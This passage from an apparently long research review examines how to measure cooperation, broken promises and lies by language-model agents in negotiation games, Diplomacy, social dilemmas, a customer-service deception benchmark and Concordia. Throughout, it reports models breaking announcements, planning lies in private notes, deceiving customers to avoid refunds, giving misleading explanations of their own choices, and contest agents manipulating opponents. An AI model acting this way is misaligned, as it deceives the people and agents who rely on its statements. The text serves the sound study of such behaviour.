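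In Yao and colleagues' sample of 40 rounds, Gemini identified 6 of the 8 abandoned agreements and correctly found none in 29 of the other 32 rounds. It reported abandoned agreements in 17.1% of all rounds in the main experiment, which the formula corrects to about 12%. But the confidence interval, calculated with Lee and colleagues' method, runs from 0 to about 26%. The labels are useful for finding examples to read, but they are a poor guide to how common abandoned agreements were.

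False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a behaviour found in 0.1% of items. Even if a judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. Judges can also miss real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that LLM judges caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns when evaluating agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports no cases, the formula can't recover the true rate, so researchers need human labels to check whether the behaviour is absent.

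### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model also defects in 10% of rounds but writes more politely, so the judge correctly labels 95% of its cooperative rounds, compared with 85% for the first, blunter model. The judge then labels 13.5% of the polite model's rounds as defections and 22.5% of the blunt model's. Correcting both figures with the blunt model's error rates gives a defection rate of 10% for the blunt model and an impossible −2% for the polite one.

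Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when LLM judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's s + c − 1 was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's, where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 is random guessing. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models put the worse one ahead with apparent confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model before comparing the two.

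The negotiation study shows that error rates can change between conditions too. In the calibration rounds, Gemini applied the label "misaligned mental models" to 4 of the 24 rounds where the human saw none. At that rate, it would apply the label to about 17% of rounds even if the agents never misunderstood each other. But when the agents could see each other's projects, it applied the label to only 1.0% of rounds, for which the formula gives an impossible true rate of −30%. The calibration rounds may have been unusually hard to judge, or Gemini may make fewer errors when both agents start with the same information. Misunderstandings probably did become rarer, since the label fell from 37.5% to 1.0% of rounds, but we can't tell from the 40 calibration rounds by how much.

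### Choosing from a list of instructions

Researchers can avoid labelling strategies afterwards by having each agent choose one before it writes. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, turned conversations into extensive-form games. An extensive-form game is a tree in which each branch is a possible move and each path ends in payoffs. It can include private information and chance events. Their method works as follows:

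1. The researchers write a finite list of instructions, such as "use an assertive tone" and "use a submissive tone". These are the moves.
2. On its turn, a player picks an instruction. A language model reads it, along with the player's private information and the conversation so far, and writes the message. The game treats the wording as a chance event.
3. The conversation ends after a fixed number of messages, or when a language model decides that it is over.
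4. Another language model reads the conversation and assigns each player a payoff.
5. A program called a solver searches for an equilibrium, which tells each player how often to pick each instruction at each point in the conversation.

The solver mainly used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for games with hidden information. It plays the game repeatedly, calculates how much more each player would have earned with a different instruction at each point, and shifts towards the instructions that would have earned more. Over many rounds, average play approaches an equilibrium in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different policy.

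Gemp and colleagues tested this on three tasks with PaLM 2, a family of Google models. In the first, two agents schedule a meeting, and each privately values some days more than others. The instruction specifies which day an agent should propose. In the second, they trade fruit that they value differently, and the instruction specifies a tone. In the third, they argue for or against a statement such as "Dogs make better companions than cats" using logic, authority or emotion, and a language model scores the debate.

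The researchers compared the solver's policy with a plain model that received no particular instruction. They measured how much a player gained by switching from the plain model to the solver's policy when both had started with the plain model. They also measured how much players could still gain by leaving the solver's policy once both were using it. The averages are over 200 generated games:

| Task | Gain from adopting the solver's policy | Gain from leaving it |
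|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

In each task, the first number is about four times the second, so the solver's policy was better than giving no instruction and fairly hard to improve on by choosing other instructions from the list. Exploitability in a conversation would be impossible to calculate if players could choose any text.

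### What the list leaves out

The equilibrium applies only to the listed instructions, and it changed when Gemp and colleagues extended the list. They started the fruit game with the tones "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and the equilibrium used "submissive" most. A language model then suggested new tones, and the researchers tested them against the current equilibrium and added the best one to the list. After they had added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" in this way, the equilibrium mostly used "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". Further additions might change the equilibrium again.

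The finite list also has a mathematical purpose. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines a similar game in which two players choose prompts for fixed language models, and proves that an equilibrium exists if each player has a finite set of prompts and can choose among them at random. That equilibrium may not hold if someone writes a better prompt. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) instead has language models write policies as computer programs. Researchers can then read exactly how a policy chooses its moves, whereas a tone still leaves the language model to decide what to write.

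The equilibrium also depends on the payoffs that the language model assigns. Gemp and colleagues checked these payoffs on short conversations with known outcomes. In the fruit game, the larger PaLM 2 model's average error was 6% of the range of possible payoffs, and it confused gains with losses in 2% of cases. For meetings, the figures were 7% and 12%. These conversations followed simple templates, so errors may be more common in real negotiations. In one negotiation, the model invented a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries while the two players were still haggling, and scored that trade instead.

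If the payoff model consistently overrates confident arguments, the solver will recommend confidence even if a fair judge wouldn't reward it. This matters more in the debate task, where the score is a matter of opinion, than in the fruit game, where a program could calculate the payoffs once someone had worked out what the players traded.

### Using each method to check the other

Gemp and colleagues used labels to check whether their instructions had worked. They gave a language model only the finished message and asked which instruction had produced it. In the debate task, it was right for 75% of messages by the smaller PaLM 2 model and 47% by the larger one, compared with 33% for guessing. It was right for 43% of tones in the fruit game (33% for guessing) and 26% of days in the meeting task (14% for guessing). Some messages clearly did not follow the instruction, such as one that proposed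 Sunday when the instruction was Wednesday.

The labelling model recognised "submissive" in only 17% of the messages written under that instruction, although the first fruit equilibrium used this tone most. The equilibrium may still be correct about which instruction gives the highest payoff, but it doesn't show that submissive negotiators do well, because the messages may not have been submissive. The labelling model might instead have missed the tone, so a person would need to read some of the messages to find out which model made the error.

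Experimenters can use instructions to test whether a strategy that labels link to good results helps cause them. In the negotiation study, the judge found "domain specialization", where agents agree to use different resources, in 43.9% of rounds with the best joint result and 7.9% of rounds where agents fell short of it without asking for too much. But the label already includes part of the success, because under the codebook it applies only if the agents keep to the division and the division reduces competition between them. An experimenter could test the proposal itself by instructing a random half of the pairs to propose such a division in their first message, whether or not the partner accepts, and letting the program compare their payoffs with those of the other half.

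## How can broken promises and lies be measured?

The label "agreement abandonment" in Yao and colleagues' codebook covered both agents that forgot a deal and agents that dropped it for a better one. Researchers who want to measure deception have to tell these cases apart, because an agent can fail to do what it said without deceiving anyone. Counting broken promises would also miss any deception that doesn't involve breaking one.

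Suppose Austria promises early in the year that its army in Budapest will support a Russian attack on Rumania in the fall. In the fall, Austria gives no such order. Several things could have happened:

| What happened | What it was | What a researcher needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Austria never meant to help | A lie | What Austria intended when it promised |
| Austria meant to help, then found a better use for the army | A change of mind | What Austria intended then and later |
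| Turkey drove the army out of Budapest in the spring | A promise Austria couldn't keep | Which orders Austria could still give |
| Russia called off the attack and told Austria | A release | What Russia wrote afterwards |

A lie is an assertion that the speaker knows to be false, so only the first row is certainly a lie. In the second row, Austria meant its promise when it made it but later broke it. It deceives Russia only if it keeps reassuring Russia after changing its plans. Austria did nothing wrong in the last two rows, unless it already expected to lose the army when it promised to use it. The orders alone look almost the same in every case. They also can't reveal a lie if Austria promised support without meaning to send it, then changed its mind and sent it.

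### Announcements chosen from a list

Broken promises are easiest to detect when agents announce a move and later choose one from the same list, because a program only has to compare the two. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way in six one-round games. Three of the games give players two options. Players decide whether to volunteer for a costly task, whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the bill is split equally, or whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the players go. In the other three, they pick a number from 0 to 5 to decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to give to a shared pool, or how much effort to put into a project that pays everyone according to the lowest effort any player makes.

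In each test, the researchers prompted a single model with what it had "publicly announced" and what two to four other players had announced, then asked for its actual move and a brief reason. They assigned all the announcements so they could cover every combination and give every model the same ones. They ran each scenario five times and kept the most common answer. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

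Shi and colleagues call every departure from an announcement a lie, but a model can't have meant to mislead anyone with an announcement it didn't write. They expect that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own too. But a model may treat a promise it never made as less binding, so it might still keep its own. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payout, and nothing in the game penalised departing from an announcement.

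The paper sorts departures by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming that everyone else does as announced:

- Win-win: the agent gains and the group is no worse off.
- Selfish: the agent gains and the group loses.
- Altruistic: the agent doesn't gain, but the group does.
- Sabotaging: neither the agent nor the group gains.

For example, three players share a lake. If they take more than 9 fish in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The agent has announced that it will take 2, and the others have announced 4 each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. If the agent takes 1 fish instead, it saves the lake and earns 1, so this is a win-win departure. Taking none is altruistic. If the agent takes 3, the lake collapses, as it would have anyway. This is sabotage under the paper's definition, but the paper's worked example leaves it unclassified.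 If the published rates follow the definition, they count some departures that harmed nobody as sabotage.

When a win-win departure was available, the models made one 72.9% of the time. The figure was 38.4% for selfish departures, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotage. The models may therefore be more reluctant to break their word at others' expense. However, the opportunities came from different games. Every profitable departure in the dinner and token games is selfish, while the volunteer and bar games offer no selfish departures, so differences between the games could explain part of the gap.

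The overall rate also mixes promises to cooperate with announcements of defection. In the dinner game, GPT-5 departed from half of its announcements because it always ordered the expensive dish, even when it had announced the cheap one. Across the nine models, the paper's tables imply that models ordered the expensive dish after about 77% of their announcements of the cheap one. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), people defected after 27.6% of their statements that they would cooperate. That figure is more comparable to the 77% than to the 56.6%, although a fair comparison would need people and models to play the same game for the same payoffs.

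### Planned and unplanned breaches

To tell a lie from a change of mind, a researcher has to let agents make their own announcements and find out what they intended beforehand. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to do this with the same six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, and each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down the move it intended to make, what it would announce and how it might react to the others.
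2. The agents announced their moves in turn, so later speakers had seen the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its actual move.

After every round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted one another. The researchers counted a breach as premeditated if the agent had announced something other than the move in its private plan. Over the 18 combinations of three models and six games in which all five agents used the same model, about 79% of breaches were premeditated by this measure. The rates varied widely:

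| Model and game | Broke its announcement | Share of breaches premeditated | Departed from its plan in the announcement, then did as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, dinner | 96.7% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, bar | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, bar | 36.6% | 74% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, volunteer | 61.9% | 44% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteer | 29.2% | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, effort | 0% | – | 0% |

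The last column shows why a count of breaches can't replace a count of lies. In 22% of its turns in the bar game, Claude announced a move it hadn't planned and then made that move. Shi and colleagues describe this pattern as planning to lie and then following the announcement. But Claude may have heard the earlier speakers, revised its plan and announced the new one honestly. To distinguish these explanations, the experiment would need to ask for the agent's intention again just before it speaks.

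Claude's record of keeping promises in the effort game also depends heavily on who writes the announcements. When the agents wrote their own, all five promised full effort and gave it. In the one-round study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of its assigned announcements in the same game, and every breach was a win-win. Some of those announcements committed it to more effort than another player had promised, and the extra effort would have earned nothing. Agents that write their own announcements may rarely get into that position.

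The breach rate can also be high when agents don't exploit one another. In the dinner game, Llama broke its word in 98.4% of turns by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. The five Llama agents earned 2.99 each, close to the 3 that each gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each.

A breach rate can fall without agents learning to cooperate. In the token game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, but its average payoff stayed near 5, the payoff when nobody contributes. It had mostly stopped promising tokens that it didn't give. Claude's breach rate fell about as far, from 100% to 8%, but its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents became more cooperative as well as more honest.

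### Do models agree on what an announcement means?

Some groups in *When Agents Lie* mixed two models. When a single Llama agent dined with four GPT agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama treated announcements as commitments and adjusted its order in response, while the other models treated them as cheap talk.

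This fits the games with GPT, which broke 79% of its announcements, better than the games with Claude, which broke only 14%. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish and that Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds. The Claude agents must therefore have announced the expensive dish truthfully most of the time, so trust in false promises can't explain most of Llama's losses. Llama also broke about half of its own announcements in both groups. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 per round. The experiment is a good reason to test models in mixed groups, but it doesn't establish that they disagree about whether an announcement is binding.

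### Promises in free text

In free text, a researcher has to find the promises before checking whether they were kept. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play standard Diplomacy with messages. To measure reliability, they tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. Two copies of GPT-4o served as judges. The first marked any promises in France's messages and gave each a type and a confidence score. If it found several, the researchers used only the one with the highest score. The second judge compared that promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

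By this measure, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. Kimi promised joint attacks more often than the others, and all the models often broke such promises. But even if it had promised each type as often as Gemini did, its own rates imply that it would have broken about 48%. The type of promise made a large difference:

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of four models |
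|---|---|
| Staying out of a conflict | 10–30% |
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 19–49% |
| Joint attack | 60–78% |
| Support for another unit or position | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break the ones that would most limit their freedom. Lack of skill could produce much the same pattern, because the promises that models broke most often were also the hardest to carry out. An agent can honour a non-aggression pact by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a valid order naming the right units. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and many models told their units to hold position more than half the time. The prompt for writing orders also listed the supports an agent could give its own units, but the agent had to work out supports for other powers itself.

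The judges' instructions don't separate these cases. Judges must count a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise and assess whether the player was under severe pressure, but they have no label for an agent that couldn't comply or one whose ally had released it from the promise. They must also treat phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as possible promises, so they could count a suggestion that the other player rejected as a broken promise.

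The tracker can also miss betrayals, because it checks only the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi told Italy to pull back two armies and said it would then move its army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied. About a year and a half later in the game, Kimi used its army in Tuscany to help invade Italy. A judge that checked only the orders right after the offer would probably have recorded a kept promise.

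A check of GPT-4o's judging across three runs on 50 messages gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. This measures how consistent the model's labels are between runs, not how well they match human judgment.

Duffy and colleagues also found indirect evidence that promises can restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score in games with messages, but its lead over Kimi was only 0.65 points, well within chance (p = 0.79). Without messages, its lead was 3.1 points (p = 0.021). They had noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, and they suspected it was reluctant to take land from its friends. Alternatively, Kimi may have gained more from talking, for instance by threatening weaker players. A lead that is significant in only one condition also isn't enough to show that messages changed it. They would need to test the difference between the two leads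 directly.

Winning at Diplomacy is a poor measure of skill at persuasion or deceit. Meta's agent Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy rather than better communication, according to Duffy and colleagues' summary of *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024).

### Using the value of moves to find suspicious proposals

A researcher can also judge a promise before anyone has had a chance to break it, by asking how much its author would gain from doing so. Suppose Turkey asks Austria to move its army out of Serbia and promises to stay in Bulgaria. A program trained to evaluate Diplomacy positions might predict the following numbers of supply centres (the figures are invented):

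| | Austria | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| They make no deal | 5 | 5 |
| Both do as agreed | 6 | 5.5 |
| Austria leaves and Turkey attacks | 3 | 8 |

Once Austria has left, Turkey gains 2.5 centres by breaking its word, and Austria ends with two fewer than if it had refused the proposal. A proposal that sounds generous deserves suspicion when its author would gain this much by breaking it. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan et al., 2025) applies this idea to Diplomacy. For the one-round games, Shi and colleagues calculated the gain exactly, as an agent's best payoff from breaking its word minus its payoff from keeping it, assuming everyone else does as announced. In Diplomacy, a program has to estimate the payoffs, and each message has to be translated into the orders it proposes.

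The calculation measures temptation, not intent. An honest Turkey would face the same 2.5-centre temptation, and some liars break promises for very little gain. The calculation is more informative when combined with a record of what agents did. If Turkey often keeps its word when it could gain 2.5 centres by breaking it, that is better evidence of honesty than keeping promises it had no reason to break. Duffy and colleagues' breach rates would be easier to interpret alongside such estimates, since the models may have kept their promises of neutrality so often simply because they would have gained nothing by attacking.

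### Checking what the agent knew

Agents also make false claims about facts, and there the difficulty is to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses it with KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases. In one example, a shop owes a customer a refund to their card but would prefer to keep the money. The test runs as follows:

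1. The model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. A case counts towards the deception rate only if the answer is right.
2. The same model serves the customer, who is played by another language model. A private prompt gives it a business reason to avoid paying, without telling it to lie. In a second version, the prompt does tell it to lie, and in a control version it has no such conflict.
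3. A judge, GPT-5.1, reads the conversation without seeing the private prompt. A program accepts its finding of a lie only if the judge supplies a quotation that matches something the agent wrote.

The customer is owed something in 64 of the cases. In the other 48, the company is right to refuse, which tests whether the model and the judge can recognise a justified denial. The researchers tested 18 models and found large differences in how often they lied to a customer who began with little trust in them:

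| Model | Business reason only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro lied about equally often when told to lie, but DeepSeek lied far more often than Gemini when the models merely had a reason to. An experiment that only told models to lie would not have shown this difference.

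The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. This hardly affected how often the models lied, but it greatly affected how often their lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most under the business incentive alone, about 18% of lies succeeded against distrustful customers and 58% against trusting ones. Counting only successful lies would therefore partly measure how easily the listener is fooled.

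The knowledge check shows that the model knew what the customer was owed, but not that it knew the fee or deadline it later mentioned did not exist. The control version helps by showing how often a model invents such things when it has no reason to. The rule about quotations stops the judge from making up evidence, but the judge could still misread a real sentence, so people separately validated its labels. The rule also leaves out deception by silence, because an agent that never mentions the refund may not write anything false.

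Researchers could adapt the check to promises. Before a Diplomacy agent negotiates, they could test whether it can write the order that supports a given ally, much as they can have an agent play Cleanup alone to see whether it can clean. Because the ally may release the agent from its promise, the judge would have to read every message between the promise and the move, including the ally's, as well as the promise and the orders.

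### Is stated reasoning evidence of intent?

The reasons a language model gives for a choice may not show what it intended. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how far the reasons accompanying each of 20,428 breaches in the one-round games acknowledged the broken announcement. They conclude that most models broke their promises without saying so. In the published counts, about 54% of the reasons either don't mention the announcement or mention it without acknowledging the breach. But such reasons are the majority for only four of the nine models. The share is 85% for GPT-5 mini and 89% for GPT-5 nano, which account for much of the total, and 21% for Qwen3-235B.

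A model's failure to mention the announcement is also weak evidence that the model was unaware. The prompt included the announcement and asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could consider the announcement without mentioning it. The researchers note that some companies filter their models' reasoning before users see it.

Models' written explanations of their choices can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained one breach by saying, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more." The researchers had assigned that announcement, so Claude couldn't have made it for that reason. The paper nevertheless gives this explanation as an example of the highest level of awareness. In another case, Qwen3-30B argued that it should keep its promise to take no fish and concluded that "0 is optimal", but then took 5 fish.

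A plan written before the announcement is better evidence, because the agent can't have made it up to explain a move it has already chosen. In the repeated games, the plans often matched what the agents later did. But the researchers showed each agent its own plan again before the final choice, so the plan may have influenced the move as well as predicted it. Asking an agent separately what it will do and what it will say may also suggest to it that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues call their measure "self-reported premeditation" and warn that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model.

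Looking inside a model doesn't yet settle whether it lied, either. KnownLieBench used a technique that translates a model's internal states into the words they make more likely, and measured how strongly two models favoured "yes" over "no" on whether a customer was entitled to something. When the prompt told the models to deny the entitlement, this signal was weaker at the point of answering. According to the paper, the signal isn't a direct measure of belief or intent, and the pilot used only 16 short scenarios in which the prompt asked for deception.

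Experimenters can learn more about the role of written plans by removing or hiding them. In the repeated games, they could let some agents announce and move without planning first, and have others write plans that are hidden before the final choice. If all these agents broke their word about as often as before, the plans probably reflected an existing tendency. If agents broke their word much less often without a plan, the planning stage, which was meant to detect deception, would be causing some of it.

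## How does Concordia score cooperation when every action is text?

In most of the experiments so far, a program determined the result of each agent's move. Language models read promises and negotiations, but the rules of Diplomacy still determined how the armies moved. In Concordia, a language model can also decide what an action does, so its mistakes change the world the agents continue to act in. Scoring cooperation there requires deciding how far to trust that model and what to count.

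### Following one action

Suppose that Ada is a baker with 10 coins and that Ben sells flour. (The example is invented, but the steps follow Vezhnevets and colleagues' 2023 description of Concordia.)

1. Ada's program retrieves relevant memories and puts together a prompt. In one common design, the language model first answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person is Ada, and what does such a person do in such a situation?
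2. Ada states an intention: "Ada pays Ben 6 coins for a sack of flour and promises him 3 more tomorrow."
3. The game master decides whether this is possible and what comes of it. It writes an event statement, a sentence that records what happened.
4. It updates the grounded variables, which are the quantities the experimenter has told it to track. Ada's money falls to 4 coins.
5. It sends each agent an observation. Ben learns that Ada has paid him, while Cleo, who is across town, learns nothing.
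6. It advances the clock, and the agents act again.

If Ada and Cleo had both tried to buy the last sack, the game master would have decided who got it.

The 6 coins are fairly safe because the game master keeps a number for each agent's money. The promised 3 coins are not safe unless the experimenter has made debts a grounded variable too. Otherwise, the promise exists only as a sentence in the agents' memories and the game master's records, and whether Ada has to pay tomorrow depends on whether the game master retrieves that sentence and how it interprets it. This is the same uncertain enforcement discussed earlier, where promised side payments removed the dilemma only if the game master enforced more than half of them.

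### How much the game master decides

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) describes the second version of Concordia, in which users build the game master from components, just as they build the agents. A component can combine ordinary code with calls to a language model, so one might subtract coins by arithmetic while another uses the model to decide how the town reacts to a strike. Designers can leave nearly everything to the model or hold it to fixed rules. Two Concordia experiments may therefore differ greatly in how much of the score depends on interpretation.

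The second version also lets agents act in the same time step, take turns, or act whenever they like. This choice can change the incentives in a dilemma. If B sees A's move before choosing its own in a Prisoner's Dilemma, B can reward or punish A within the same round, which gives A a reason to cooperate that it lacks when both move at once.

Vezhnevets and colleagues expect people to use Concordia to compare AI systems, tell stories or model societies, and they warn that a single scenario can't serve all these purposes equally well. A fair comparison needs standard conditions and reproducible results. A storyteller may prefer a game master that departs from the procedure to improve the plot, but in a test of cooperation this would introduce error. If the game master let a neighbour discover every broken promise because discovery makes a better story, defection would be less rewarding than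 the experimenter had intended.

### Does the game master keep track of the situation?

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 short simulations in Concordia using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They mainly tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, but also examined the consequences the game master wrote.

Each simulation had two characters and ended with a remark that the listener could take literally or not. In one, the speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" when the window's handle is broken. The experimenters varied who knew about the handle. If only the listener knows, the listener should treat the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether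 the window still opens.

The listener picked its next action from four options, so its answer was easy to check. It often picked the wrong one. Telling it what the other character believed made no clear difference.

The game master wrote in free text, first turning the chosen actions into an event statement and then describing how the event affected each character. GPT-4o-mini rated, from 1 to 5, how well these effects fitted the original scenario and the attempted action. The highest average rating was 2.11. Two human annotators checked the ratings, and Lombardi and Lenci report that the model came closer to human judgment when rating finished text than when reasoning to produce the effects.

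The game master can lose information when it summarizes. In one example, its notes included a character's belief that another character had noticed his sister. It left this belief out when it condensed the actions and observations into an event statement, and the effect it then wrote made little sense in the original situation. It could lose a side deal from one summary to the next in the same way.

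The low ratings are an imperfect measure of the game master's reliability. The same small model wrote and graded the effects, and the agents had often chosen unsuitable actions, which may have lowered the ratings of the effects that followed. The study also compared each effect with its scenario, not with a second run of the same action, so it doesn't show whether the game master would give the same result twice.

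Newer versions of the software make that easier to test. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* lists a feature that saves a simulation at the end of a turn and reloads it later. An experimenter could reload the simulation just before Ada makes her offer, have the game master resolve the same sentence fifty times, and count how often the flour changes hands.

### A game without rewards

The 2024 Concordia contest needed a definition of cooperation that would work in any text world. Smith and colleagues start with the substrate, E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩. Like the Markov game in the first section, it has states S, actions A and a transition function p, but it has no reward function. It also includes observations O, because players may see only part of the state. In Concordia, observations and actions can be any English text, and the game master acts as the transition function.

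A substrate therefore determines what happens but doesn't measure how well the agents did. To get a score, Smith and colleagues add a background strategy ρ and a mode m to the substrate E, forming a scenario, G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩. The modes come from Melting Pot. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent form the majority, and in visitor mode the focal agent is in the minority.

The designers then classify the possible strategies in each substrate as cooperative or non-cooperative before anyone plays. A focal agent's score, s(G, π), depends on the proportion of players in the group who play cooperatively. The designers also try to make every scenario "cooperation-eliciting", meaning the focal agent can do well at its own goal only by finding and using opportunities for mutual gain.

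A small example shows how the proportion behaves. Suppose that a group has five players and the background players never change what they do:

| Group | Score if the focal agent cooperates | Score if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor among four cooperators | 100% | 80% |
| Visitor among four defectors | 20% | 0% |
| Four residents and one cooperator | 100% | 20% |
| Four residents and one defector | 80% | 0% |

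A defector in the first row scores as well as a cooperator in the last, so scores are comparable only between agents that faced the same scenario. Within each row, cooperating always scores higher, even for a visitor exploited by four defectors. Smith and colleagues also want agents to resist non-cooperative strategies, but resisting raises this score only if it persuades some of the defectors to change.

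### The five substrates

The contest used five substrates. Before it began, the designers tagged each with the abilities they thought it required:

| Substrate | The problem | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then make a move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to end up in the same pub but prefer different ones, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
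| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or work, and the boss gives way if enough of them strike | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy influential villagers at home | Negotiation, persuasion |

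The organisers varied the time, the place and the number of players. They also gave every character a life history that the contestants couldn't see in advance, so a team couldn't write an agent for a particular merchant or worker. Contestants had two months to test their agents in public scenarios, and the final evaluation used 14 new ones.

### Individual returns instead of cooperative shares

The contest ranked agents by their individual returns rather than by the proportion of cooperators. The 2023 Melting Pot contest used the same kind of measure. Smith and colleagues argue that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well for themselves, so their returns could serve as an indirect measure of their cooperation.

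That depends on their partners. Consider four rounds of the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0:

| Partner's strategy | Return from always cooperating | Return from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 12 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat | 12 | 7 |
| Always defect | 0 | 4 |

"Always cooperate" earns more than "always defect" only against tit-for-tat. Even then, an agent that cooperates for three rounds and defects in the last earns 13. If the designers count "always cooperate" as cooperative and "always defect" as not, "always cooperate" scores higher on the proportion of cooperators in every row. Ranking the two strategies by payoff gives a different result in the first and third rows.

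The contest probably included some such cases. Its designers list naive altruists among their background strategies and deliberately put uncooperative players into some evaluation scenarios. Smith and colleagues also write that the test scenarios offered many chances to exploit irrational behaviour. Unlike the proportion of cooperators, returns penalise an agent that lets itself be exploited. But an agent can also earn a high return by exploiting an altruist, and the total doesn't show whether it exploited others or cooperated with them.

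The designers could have tested their assumption by placing known cooperators and defectors in each substrate and comparing their returns, as Hughes and colleagues did for Cleanup and Harvest. The contest paper reports no such comparison.

Some contestants didn't treat the contest as a test of general goodwill. The peace_agent team described the environment as zero-sum and said its agent manipulated opponents by repeating their statements in altered form. Another entry, Secret AIgent, tried to detect clones of itself and cooperate with them. This could help in resident mode, but it is little evidence of how the agent treats strangers. Secret AIgent finished only 20th in the main rating. In a survey after the contest, participants complained that the ratings sometimes didn't match their intuitive notion of cooperation.

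### Which decisions were free text?

Smith and colleagues describe the scoring only in general terms, attributing it to the language-based reward model mentioned in the first section. Some of the substrates don't seem to need such a model. Reality Show consists of matrix games, whose payoffs a program can look up. Three others depend largely on decisions that an experimenter could list or record as a number: which pub to visit, whether to strike, and what price to accept. State Formation is the clearest case in which someone has to read an agreement to know what the players achieved.

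The paper doesn't specify, for each substrate, which scored decisions the agents wrote freely, which they chose from a list, and how each decision was converted into a score. A program seems to have computed at least some of the scores. Every scenario had a theoretical minimum and maximum, and the researchers had to replace scores of minus infinity with the minimum. A language model would be unlikely to score a negotiation as minus infinity. The scoring rules are in version 1.8.9 of the public code, which Smith and colleagues name as the contest version. Ecosyste.ms dates it to 25 November 2024, six days after the deadline for final submissions, and lists changes to the evaluation scripts.

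If agents in Reality Show picked "cooperate" or "defect" and a program looked up the payoff, a misreading by the game master can't explain a low score there, though it might in State Formation. An average over the five substrates mixes scores that such a misreading could affect with scores that it couldn't.

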